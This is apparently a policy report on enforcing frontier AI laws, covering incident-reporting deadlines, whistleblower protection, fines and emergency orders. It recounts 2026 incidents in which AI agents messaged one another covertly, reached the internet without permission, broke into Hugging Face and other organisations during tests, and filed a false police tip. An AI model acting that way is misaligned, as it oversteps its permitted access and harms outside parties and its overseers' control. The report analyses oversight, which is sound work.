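California and New York use much the same definitions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*. Someone could therefore steal the weights of the world's most capable model without triggering a report, as long as nobody had been hurt. The July text of the FRONTIER bill drops the injury condition for stolen weights and loss of control, which would give the regulator a chance to act before anyone was harmed.

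Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report an incident once they know enough to reasonably believe it has occurred. New York also allows 72 hours, while California allows 15 days from discovery. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, Illinois and California require the developer to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. "Reasonable belief" is the better trigger, because a developer that must report only what it has "discovered" can argue that it discovered nothing until it finished investigating.

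The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice turns this into deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Each deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved.

### How the 2026 incidents came to light

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed | Whom the developer told | Did a frontier AI law require a report? |
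|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | From 11 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its own models on 20 July | Hugging Face and the public, 21 July | Arguable in California and the EU |
| Claude models break into three organisations during tests | From April | Anthropic, 24 July | The organisations, 27 July; the public, 30 July | Not in California; doubtful in the EU |
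| Claude sends police a false tip | 18 July | Anthropic, 28 September | Police, 7 or 8 October; the public, 9 October | No |

Hugging Face detected the July break-in itself and announced it without knowing who was responsible, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. The rest of the timeline comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A security alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Staff linked it to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July. A 72-hour deadline starting on 20 July would not have required OpenAI to disclose any sooner.

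But people at OpenAI had seen warning signs much earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed AI agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and on 5 July the security team opened an incident. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered, and testing resumed after staff made repairs.

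The reporting duties in New York and Illinois do not begin until January 2027. California's duty was in force, but the break-in caused no known injuries, so only the clause on deception could have applied. The agents bypassed OpenAI's controls, but a lawyer could argue that they deceived no one. If the clause did apply, OpenAI had until 4 August to report. California exempts these reports from its public records law, so outsiders can't look up whether a company filed one. In Europe, OpenAI could have argued that the AI Act did not cover a research prototype.

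OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. A configuration error had left the test environments connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no access. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the break-ins. A wider search found a fourth case in September, according to SecurityWeek.

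Nobody was hurt in these tests, and Anthropic found no deliberate attempt by a model to escape, so California's definition did not cover them. Google had a similar incident in May, when its Gemini model broke into three companies during a test conducted by Irregular, the same outside firm Anthropic had used. The public learned of it in September from the *Wall Street Journal*, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026).

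Another long delay involved a much less dangerous act. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had exploited software flaws, worked around data restrictions and submitted sensitive forms on real websites. In one test, the company had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. The model submitted a made-up tip on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder.

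Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police say Anthropic told them on 7 October, while Anthropic says it was 8 October, "as soon as our technical review was complete". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website had marked the tip as spam and that the police did not know about it until Anthropic called. The police described the two-month delay as "unacceptable". Anthropic also briefed the White House and notified each government agency whose website was involved.

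No frontier AI law required any of this. The tip injured nobody, and Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models, so it may not count as a frontier model. If a 72-hour rule had applied from 28 September, the police would have heard by 1 October, and the delay would have been 75 days instead of 81.

### Incidents the developer missed

A developer that never searches its logs does not trigger the deadline for reporting incidents it would have found there. It may also look safer than a competitor that searches carefully and publishes what it finds. To close this gap, a law could also make developers report near misses and incidents they should have known about.

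Under a "should have known" rule, the deadline would run from when a reasonably careful developer would have noticed the incident. Nobody has settled what reasonable monitoring of AI agents involves, so companies and regulators could argue about that date for months. The law could prevent much of this argument by listing minimum checks. For example, if developers had to scan the logs of every internet-connected test within a week, Anthropic should have found the false tip by 25 July.

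A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Suppose OpenAI had been required to report one such event, the agents' unauthorised internet access, within 72 hours of opening the security incident on 5 July. The report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the break-in at Hugging Face. A regulator might not have understood in three days how significant the access was, since OpenAI's own response team had not. But whoever wrote the report would have had to ask what other teams had seen, and might have learned about the messages from May.

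The FDA's medical device rules already contain versions of both ideas. A manufacturer is generally considered aware of a reportable event as soon as any employee is, so it can't plead that the news never reached the right manager. It must also report, within 30 days, a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, even if nobody was hurt the first time.

Reports of near misses could overwhelm a small office. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it found various configuration errors that models had used without compromising any outside system. Requiring a separate report on each within 72 hours would take up time that the incident desk needs for emergencies. Developers could instead list minor cases in a quarterly summary and send urgent reports only when a model had gained unauthorized access.

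Developers will also report fewer near misses if each report can lead to a fine. Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, though not for accidents or crimes. An AI regulator could offer similar leniency for prompt reports and keep full penalties for concealment.

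The regulator should also pass warnings on quickly. Anthropic found its break-ins only because OpenAI had published its own. Illinois's agency doesn't have to publish its first summary of incidents until January 2029, and after that it has to publish only one a year. If the regulator issued a short bulletin within days, without the company's name if necessary, other developers would know what to look for.

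### Protection for staff and channels for outsiders

Employees may know about a problem long before their company reports it. Illinois protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for disclosing what they reasonably believe is a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Covered employees can call the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the employee who made the report every month, and report to officers and directors every quarter, excluding any who are implicated.

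California's SB 53 requires nearly the same internal channel, though Davis Wright Tremaine presents the channel as an advance on California's law. California also protects covered employees who report to its attorney general or a federal authority. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

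These definitions leave out many of the people likely to notice a problem first. An engineer who maintains servers might notice strange traffic but have no responsibility for safety incidents. Irregular's staff could have spotted the configuration error in Anthropic's tests, but they did not work for the developer. General employment laws fill some of the gaps. Illinois's Whistleblower Act covers ordinary employees who report illegal conduct or a substantial and specific danger to the public. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, but the state's labour law protects employees, former employees and independent contractors in similar circumstances. Protection is weaker at the federal level, because the July FRONTIER text dropped the whistleblower protections that were in the June draft.

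The EU protects a wider group. Its Whistleblower Directive covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and since August 2026 it has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act. In November 2025 the AI Office opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in any official EU language. Someone who goes to the press is protected only in certain cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. The directive would also be of limited use to an engineer dismissed in San Francisco, where much of the relevant work happens.

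Outsiders can also report problems. Illinois and California must let the public report critical safety incidents, and companies that build products on a general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office if they think its provider has broken the rules. Hugging Face could have used a channel like this in July, though it could not have said who was responsible. The organisations that Claude broke into could not have reported the break-ins because they had not noticed them.

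### What drug regulators learned about side effects

The FDA has relied on incident reports for decades. When a drug company learns of a side effect that is serious and unexpected, it has 15 days to report it. The company includes less urgent cases in periodic reports. Companies send most of the roughly two million reports the agency receives each year, but they often hear of the cases from doctors and patients, who have no legal duty to report a drug's side effects to anyone.

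Most drug side effects are never reported to a regulator. In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had compared voluntary reports with more complete records. In the median study, 94 percent of adverse reactions had gone unreported. Serious reactions were reported more often in some studies of general practice, but in several hospital studies they went unreported about as often as the rest.

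A few good reports can still be enough to act on when the harm is rare and striking. In 1999, American health officials suspended use of a new rotavirus vaccine after 15 reports of a bowel obstruction in infants. Reports are much less useful for measuring how often a harm occurs, because they don't show how many people took the drug without trouble, and doctors may report more when a drug is new or in the news.

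In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a system that would search for harm instead of waiting for reports. That system, Sentinel, searches insurance claims and medical records covering many millions of people. Insurers and health systems keep their own data, run the FDA's searches on them and send back summaries. After receiving many reports of bleeding in patients taking the blood thinner dabigatran, the agency used a pilot version of Sentinel to compare patients starting dabigatran with those starting warfarin, an older drug. In 2012 it announced that bleeding did not appear to be more common with dabigatran. That finding was not conclusive, and a larger FDA study of Medicare patients later found more bleeding in the gut but fewer strokes and deaths with dabigatran.

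Anthropic's July review worked in a similar way. It found incidents that neither the company nor the victims it reached had noticed. Six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, had led to a break-in. The search took about two days. A regulator could write such searches, have every developer run them each month, and ask for the totals and the full records of the worst cases. Most confidential data would stay with the developers.

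The developer would still control the logs, which is a bigger problem here than in medicine, where insurers have little reason to hide a drug's side effects. The regulator would need a rule on how long developers must keep their logs, and its inspectors could stage harmless incidents to check whether the searches find them.

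## Corrective orders, fines and the power to stop a model

A regulator that has evidence of a violation can fine the developer, order it to fix a specific failing, or stop it from using the model. Companies tend to treat fines as a cost of doing business, so a fine deters them only if it exceeds what they earn from the violation.

### When a fine deters

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard test for whether a fine deters in 1968. If *p* is the chance of punishment, *F* the fine and *G* the gain from breaking the rule, a company that cares only about money will comply when *p* × *F* is greater than *G*. A $10 million fine with a one-in-ten chance of punishment has an expected cost of $1 million, so it won't deter such a company from a violation that earns $2 million.

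Suppose a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue could make an extra $200 million in profit by cutting its safety tests short and releasing a model early.

| Penalty | Amount | Share of revenue | Expected cost at a 50% chance | Expected cost at a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fine of $1 million | $1 million | 0.002% | $0.5 million | $0.1 million |
| $1 million a day for a year | $365 million | 0.73% | $183 million | $37 million |
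| EU maximum of 3% | $1.5 billion | 3% | $750 million | $150 million |
| $10 million a day for a year | $3.65 billion | 7.3% | $1.8 billion | $365 million |

The developer earns $1 million in about ten and a half minutes, so a single fine of that size would not deter it even if punishment were certain. A fine of $1 million a day for a year would deter it only if the chance of punishment were above 55 percent, and the EU's maximum fine would do so only if the chance were above 13 percent.

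The chance of punishment depends on both detecting a violation and winning the case. If a regulator detects one violation in three and wins half its cases, the chance is one in six. The EU maximum fine would then have an expected cost of $250 million, which is only just enough to deter the violation. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, and at the same odds a fine of 1 percent of revenue would have an expected cost of only $83 million.

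Daily fines grow while a violation stays hidden, which partly makes up for a low chance of detection. At $1 million a day, a developer that concealed an incident for 200 days could owe $200 million. But shortening a test is a single act, and lawyers could argue for years about whether that violation "continues" after the release.

Even a very large fine may not worry investors. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) $5 billion for breaking an earlier privacy order. The fine was 9 percent of Facebook's revenue the previous year, three times the share that the EU's AI Act allows, yet the company's share price rose when the news broke. The settlement left Facebook's advertising business largely intact.

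Becker's test leaves out bad publicity, lawsuits and staff resignations, which also deter violations. It also leaves out the benefit of getting ahead of competitors, and a developer might value a few months' lead at far more than $200 million. A company can't pay more than it owns, so no fine could match the damage from a catastrophe. To prevent a catastrophe, a regulator needs the power to give orders before the harm occurs.

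### Penalties in five regimes

| Regime | Fines | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
| California SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | No special power |
| New York RAISE Act | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | No special power |
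| Illinois SB 315 | Civil penalties, which the attorney general seeks in court | No special power |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10,000 a day for registration failures; up to $10 million a day for breaching an emergency order | Commerce Secretary can issue orders for 45 and then 90 days |

California's and New York's fines are too small to deter a very large developer on their own. They may still matter because a public lawsuit by an attorney general is embarrassing and can encourage customers or investors to sue.

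The EU's maximum fine rises with the company's size, but the Commission can impose a fine only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, on ai-act-law.eu, sets the same maximum for a provider that withholds information, refuses access to a model or ignores a measure the Commission has requested. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 percent for withholding information or access, but Article 101 does not include one.

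The FRONTIER bill would also make it a crime to wilfully violate an emergency order, punishable by up to ten years in prison. Unlike a company's fine, the cost of which falls on shareholders, a prison sentence would punish an executive personally.

### How the EU can order a change

The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists what the Commission may request of a provider "where necessary and appropriate":

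- Comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative.
- Reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern".
- Restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

Article 55 sets out the duties to assess risks, secure the model and report serious incidents, but the compliance measure does not mention it. If a provider protected its weights badly, the Commission would apparently have to evaluate the model before it could request better protection. It could instead fine the provider for breaking Article 55, or go straight to restricting the model. Legislators could fix this by adding Article 55 to the compliance measure.

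Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. This gets the fix in place faster than a contested case, but the Commission has to check later that the provider kept its promise.

A regulation in force since 10 August 2026 also lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens a case. There must be an urgent risk of serious harm to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects, but the Commission needs only a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces the regulation's text.

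Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file, including other companies' secrets, if they agree not to share those secrets with their client. The Commission must prove its case, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the end of a violation to impose a fine, and each step in its investigation restarts that period.

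### The 45-day and 90-day orders

The July FRONTIER text would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The U.S. House of Representatives bill defines this as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending". Suppose the Secretary serves an order on 1 March:

1. The order binds the developer immediately. The Secretary must normally give the company a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this if the danger is too close.
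2. The developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and rule within 30 days, so by 10 April at the latest.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, on 15 April. If the Secretary rules early, it lapses seven days after the ruling.
4. To keep the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order before the provisional one lapses, with a written finding of the facts and reasons. A final order issued on 14 April would last 90 days, until 13 July.
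5. The Secretary can renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that point.

The government bears the burden of proof at the hearing, but the Secretary only has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define that phrase. In the federal rules for suspending contractors, it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. The Secretary also chooses the hearing officer and makes the final decision, so a developer would be appealing to the official who stopped its model.

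Courts could not review a provisional order, except on constitutional claims, until the Secretary had issued a final one. A mistaken order could therefore stop a product for 45 days without ordinary judicial review. That is a serious power, but suspending the order while a court studied the evidence could defeat the order's purpose. To limit abuse, the bill requires the Secretary to send each order to Congress within three days and answer a request to lift it within 14 days, and it bars a second provisional order on the same facts.

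The order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. Otherwise, a developer could comply by fine-tuning the model slightly and renaming it. The power over internal use is equally important, because the prototype in the Hugging Face break-in was never for sale. To use it in that case, the Secretary would still have needed to argue that agents able to hack one company might soon cause mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.

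The bill is weak on less urgent failings. If an IVO finds poor security but no imminent catastrophe, it recommends a fix, and the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do. The developer can be fined for not replying, but the section's list of finable violations doesn't include rejecting the recommendation. The licensing rules must cover when corrective action is mandatory, but breaking those rules isn't on the list either.

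In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that regulators need penalties that gradually increase in severity. A regulator whose only strong measure is a shutdown will often hesitate to use it, and companies will notice. Congress could add a penalty short of a shutdown by letting the Under Secretary turn an IVO's recommendation into a binding corrective order with a deadline and a daily fine.

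The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to block an informal demand like the one that led Anthropic to suspend access to a model. But the government could avoid the rule by giving a different reason, such as export control.

### Proof before sale

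Both kinds of order require the government to make a case against a model that already exists, whereas drug law puts the burden on the manufacturer. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking for better evidence that it was safe. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a new drug is effective as well as safe before selling it.

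The FDA has much less power over dietary supplements than over drugs. Since 1994, companies have been able to sell most supplements without approval, and the agency has to prove that a product is unsafe before banning it. In 1997 the FDA proposed limits on ephedra, a herbal stimulant used for weight loss. It did not ban ephedra supplements until 2004, by which time it had received reports of about 155 deaths. A manufacturer then fought the ban in court until 2007. The reports don't prove that ephedra caused every death, but the FDA could have kept a drug with that record off the market by withholding approval.

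Requiring approval also has drawbacks, including for patients who go without a useful drug while the FDA reviews it. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half without much improving their quality. Other researchers disputed how much of the fall the law caused. Reviewers also have a reason to be too cautious, since the public is more likely to blame them for a harmful drug they approved than for a useful one they delayed.

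A regulator that approves products still needs the power to act after they go on sale, because it won't catch every problem beforehand. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it five years later after a trial showed that long-term use roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

Delay would be more expensive in AI because models become outdated quickly. If a new model would bring in an extra $1 billion a month, a ten-month review like the FDA's standard one would cost its developer $10 billion. Customers would also wait longer for improvements, including better tools for finding security flaws. Requiring approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, would not by itself stop the developer from using the model internally during the review.

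Developers also have no agreed way to prove that a model is safe. A strict standard could amount to a ban, while a loose one could make approval a formality that leads people to think a dangerous model is safe.

The FDA's rule for first trials in humans is a better fit. A company submits its evidence and may begin after 30 days unless the agency puts the trial on hold. An AI developer could file its evidence before a release or wide internal use. The regulator could impose a hold if, for example, the evidence on biological weapons was inadequate, and the developer would have to supply what was missing. The staffing estimate for a small regulator allows six weeks to evaluate each major release, so testing would have to start before the filing or the waiting period would have to be longer than 30 days.

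### Silicon Valley Bank

Regulators with strong powers sometimes fail to use them. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 after customers withdrew $42 billion in one day. The Federal Reserve supervised the bank. Its own review, published that April, concluded that supervisors had found many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners noticed weaknesses in how it managed the risk of rising interest rates in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but issued no formal finding about them until November 2022. They planned to lower the bank's rating for that risk, but the bank failed first. Supervisors started drafting an agreement in August 2022 that would have required improvements, and still had not delivered it seven months later.

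Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressured to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. Michael Barr, who led the review, partly blamed policies from before he took office, so he had some personal stake in that explanation. But the Federal Reserve's inspector general also found that supervision had not kept up with the bank's rapid growth.

An AI regulator could easily make the same mistake. Its evidence will often be ambiguous, and a developer can always promise that the next version will fix the problem. Each finding should therefore come with a deadline for fixing it. If the developer misses the deadline, the next penalty should apply automatically unless a senior official gives written reasons for allowing more time. Bank regulators already have similar automatic rules, but those rules depend on a bank's capital, and Silicon Valley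 Bank's official capital ratios looked healthy. AI regulators would be safer tying penalties to missed deadlines than to test scores, because a dangerous model could still pass the test.

### How long the EU takes to impose a fine

The Digital Services Act, which has applied to very large online platforms since August 2023, is the closest guide to how the Commission will enforce the AI Act. Christoph notes that the Commission opened cases within months but imposed no fines in the first year. The table also includes a competition case to show how long an interim order can take.

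| Case | Commission opened it | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, over misleading account verification, advertising records and researchers' access to data | 18 December 2023 | First fine under the Act, €120 million, 5 December 2025 | Almost two years |
| AliExpress, over illegal products | 14 March 2024 | Order in July 2026 to submit an action plan | About 28 months |
| TikTok Lite, over rewards for watching videos | 22 April 2024 | Binding commitments, 5 August 2024 | 105 days |
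| Meta, over rival AI assistants on WhatsApp (competition law) | December 2025 | Interim order by June 2026 | About six months |

The Commission sent X its preliminary findings in July 2024, after seven months, and took another 17 months to reach a decision. AliExpress had until 20 October 2026 to submit its plan, and Sorainen's *European Legal Update* (2026) notes that the company could face recurring penalties if it does not comply.

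TikTok moved much faster because the Commission threatened to suspend the rewards feature while it investigated. TikTok switched the feature off in the EU two days later, then promised not to bring it back. The feature was a small part of TikTok's business, so a developer would probably fight harder to keep its main model on sale.

The Meta case shows the risk of relying on interim orders. According to European Interest's *Commission implements interim measures to ensure free access to WhatsApp*, the Commission ordered Meta to restore rival assistants' free access to WhatsApp for the rest of the investigation. Six months is quick for a competition case, but a frontier developer could release several models in that time. The AI Act's emergency power would have to work in days to help much against a dangerous model.

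### The EU's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

By 31 July 2026, two days before its enforcement powers began, the Commission was talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins, according to Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office sent its first formal information requests to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions.

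According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the office later sent requests about the break-ins because it considered the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient. In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

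On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a Commission spokesperson saying it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced a case or found that either company broke the law.

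The main legal obstacle is the AI Act's exemption for research and testing before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argues that the exemption clearly covers these incidents and that lawmakers never imagined agents escaping from tests. A Commission official agreed, saying "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but said the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays both views from Euronews, which reported that the Hugging Face incident had affected customers in the EU.

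The official's argument is sensible policy but has little support in the Act's text. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for use in Europe, and an escaped prototype may do damage there without anyone having supplied it. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as a deliberate trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes a break-in during a faulty test.

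The Commission would have a stronger argument if it focused on the companies' other models. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from developing, selling or using those models. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell such models in the EU. If the same poor test controls also created risks in the development of models they sell, the Commission could pursue that failure without claiming that the prototype was on the market. People familiar with the matter made a similar argument to Bloomberg, saying the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

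The break-ins began when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. The companies could argue that a fine for conduct in that period would be retroactive. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found that the poor controls had continued into August.

If the Commission opened cases in December and took as long as it did with X, it would issue any fines around the end of 2028. Campaigners want it to move faster. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three non-profits and their allies urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The Commission would be wise to start with an evaluation, because the results could support binding commitments long before any fine.

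A fine would also have political consequences. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law in July, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price", as Soares reported. If officials hesitate to impose large fines on American companies, those companies will not take the 3 percent maximum seriously.

### Limits set by American courts

In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled that when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks civil penalties for fraud, the accused has a right to a jury trial. The commission had ordered George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, to pay $300,000 after a hearing before its own judge. The ruling came more than ten years after the case began.

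The *Jarkesy* ruling makes it risky for Congress to let a new AI regulator impose fines by itself. The FRONTIER bill largely avoids the problem because the Attorney General would have to sue for them. But then a violation goes unpunished if the Justice Department has other priorities, and government lawyers may have to explain model evaluations to a jury. *Jarkesy* would probably not prevent the Secretary from issuing an emergency order, because such an order doesn't impose a fine.

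In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, decided a day later, the court ended the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law, so judges now decide for themselves what the law means. For example, a judge could decide that a catastrophe is "impending" only if it is likely within days, even if the Secretary thought a few months was close enough. Courts must still respect discretion that Congress has clearly given to an agency, as the bill does when it tells the Under Secretary to set criteria for a substantial modification. Congress could reduce the uncertainty by defining "impending" itself or expressly leaving the definition to the Secretary.

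Courts would defer more to the Secretary's factual findings, and could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. A careful written record, including the test results and the reasons for rejecting the developer's explanation, would therefore be the best protection against losing in court.

### Litigating against rich companies

A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue could spend 0.2 percent of it, $100 million, on a lawsuit. That would fund the entire regulator in the levy example for a year. The developer also knows its systems better than the government does and can hire many of the experts the government would want as witnesses.

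Large cases can take years and still fail. The FTC sued Facebook, now Meta, in December 2020 over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, and a judge ruled for the company in November 2025. On 14 October, the agency also sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny cites.

A regulator facing costs like these will be tempted to settle for small penalties or to pursue smaller companies. Clear duties with deadlines would help, because proving that a company missed a 72-hour deadline is far easier than proving that its precautions were inadequate. A separate litigation fund would let the regulator pursue one large case without cutting inspections.

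Delay also makes a fine cheaper. If a company can earn 10 percent a year on its money, a fine due in five years costs it 62 percent as much as one due today. The developer in the earlier example had a one-in-six chance of paying the EU maximum. A five-year delay would reduce its expected cost from $250 million to $155 million, well below the $200 million it gained from the violation. Congress could remove most of this advantage by charging interest from the date of the violation, at a rate close to what the company earns on its investments.

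## Independence from politicians and from industry

A regulator that can afford a long lawsuit may still drop it because a politician objects, or because its own staff have come to share the company's views. Congress can make both less likely, but it has given CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, almost no legal protection. In 2026 the centre lost two directors in four months, and the White House became more involved in running it.

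### CAISSI in 2026

In April the department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead the centre, then dropped him within days. The only reason quoted in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) is that the department wanted to go in another direction while Burns was still completing the hiring process. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a *Washington Post* report that the White House removed him after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. The company was then in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had declared it a "supply chain risk" after it refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models.

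Recent work for a developer is a conflict of interest for someone who will test that developer's models. But Burns could have addressed it by selling any shares and leaving decisions about Anthropic to a deputy. If the *Post* is right, the White House objected more to Anthropic than to the conflict of interest.

His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's science office during Trump's first term. On 9 June, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on leading models, according to DIGITIMES Asia's *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. A week earlier, Executive Order 14409 had set up classified testing of models' hacking abilities. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House on 26 June asking it to let the centre publish "to the extent possible"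 (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He addressed the letter to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and only copied in the Commerce Secretary, who formally oversees the centre.

Fall resigned in July after three months, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Arvind Raman, who directs the centre's parent agency, NIST, also became the centre's acting director, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026).

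The centre still published some work. NIST lists assessments of three Chinese models released since mid-June: GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. In October the centre issued advice on handling incidents, and in November it issued a draft guide to measuring how much a model helps someone carry out a dangerous task. NIST lists no assessment of an American model after June, but the last one before that dates from before June 2025, when the centre was still called the AI Safety Institute. The order may therefore have blocked planned reports, but it did not end a regular series. Chinese models are also easier to report on, because their developers publish the weights and the centre can test them without permission.

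The centre changed its name again around the start of October, to include "super intelligence", which ABC News describes as Trump's preferred term for AI. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. About six months earlier, around the time Burns lost the job, the Commerce Secretary had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices.

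### Interference or prominence

Critics fear that the White House will soften or suppress findings that embarrass AI companies. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. A White House official explained the move by saying that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI.

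There is some evidence of greater influence. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), the advice published in October, carries the names of two much larger security agencies as well as the centre's. A small testing body may also achieve more by briefing the people who can restrict a model than by publishing a report that those people don't read.

But the centre could have gained that influence without giving up publication or adopting an informal chain of command. If a White House official calls a tester to ask for a milder conclusion, there may be no record for Congress to examine. Personal relations already affect decisions about developers. Axios' *"They screwed us"* (2026) attributes the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June largely to clashes between people at the company and people in the administration, though a White House official said "our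 hands were tied".

There is fairly strong evidence of political control over the centre's leadership and publications. Nobody has publicly shown that the White House changed a test result, but outsiders would find such a change hard to detect without published results.

### What the law can still protect

Congress has traditionally protected agencies from the president in four ways. It can give an agency's leaders fixed terms, divide power among the members of a board, forbid dismissal without a good reason such as neglect of duty, and fund the agency outside the yearly budget. The FTC had the first three protections. Its five commissioners served seven-year terms, and a 1914 law let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

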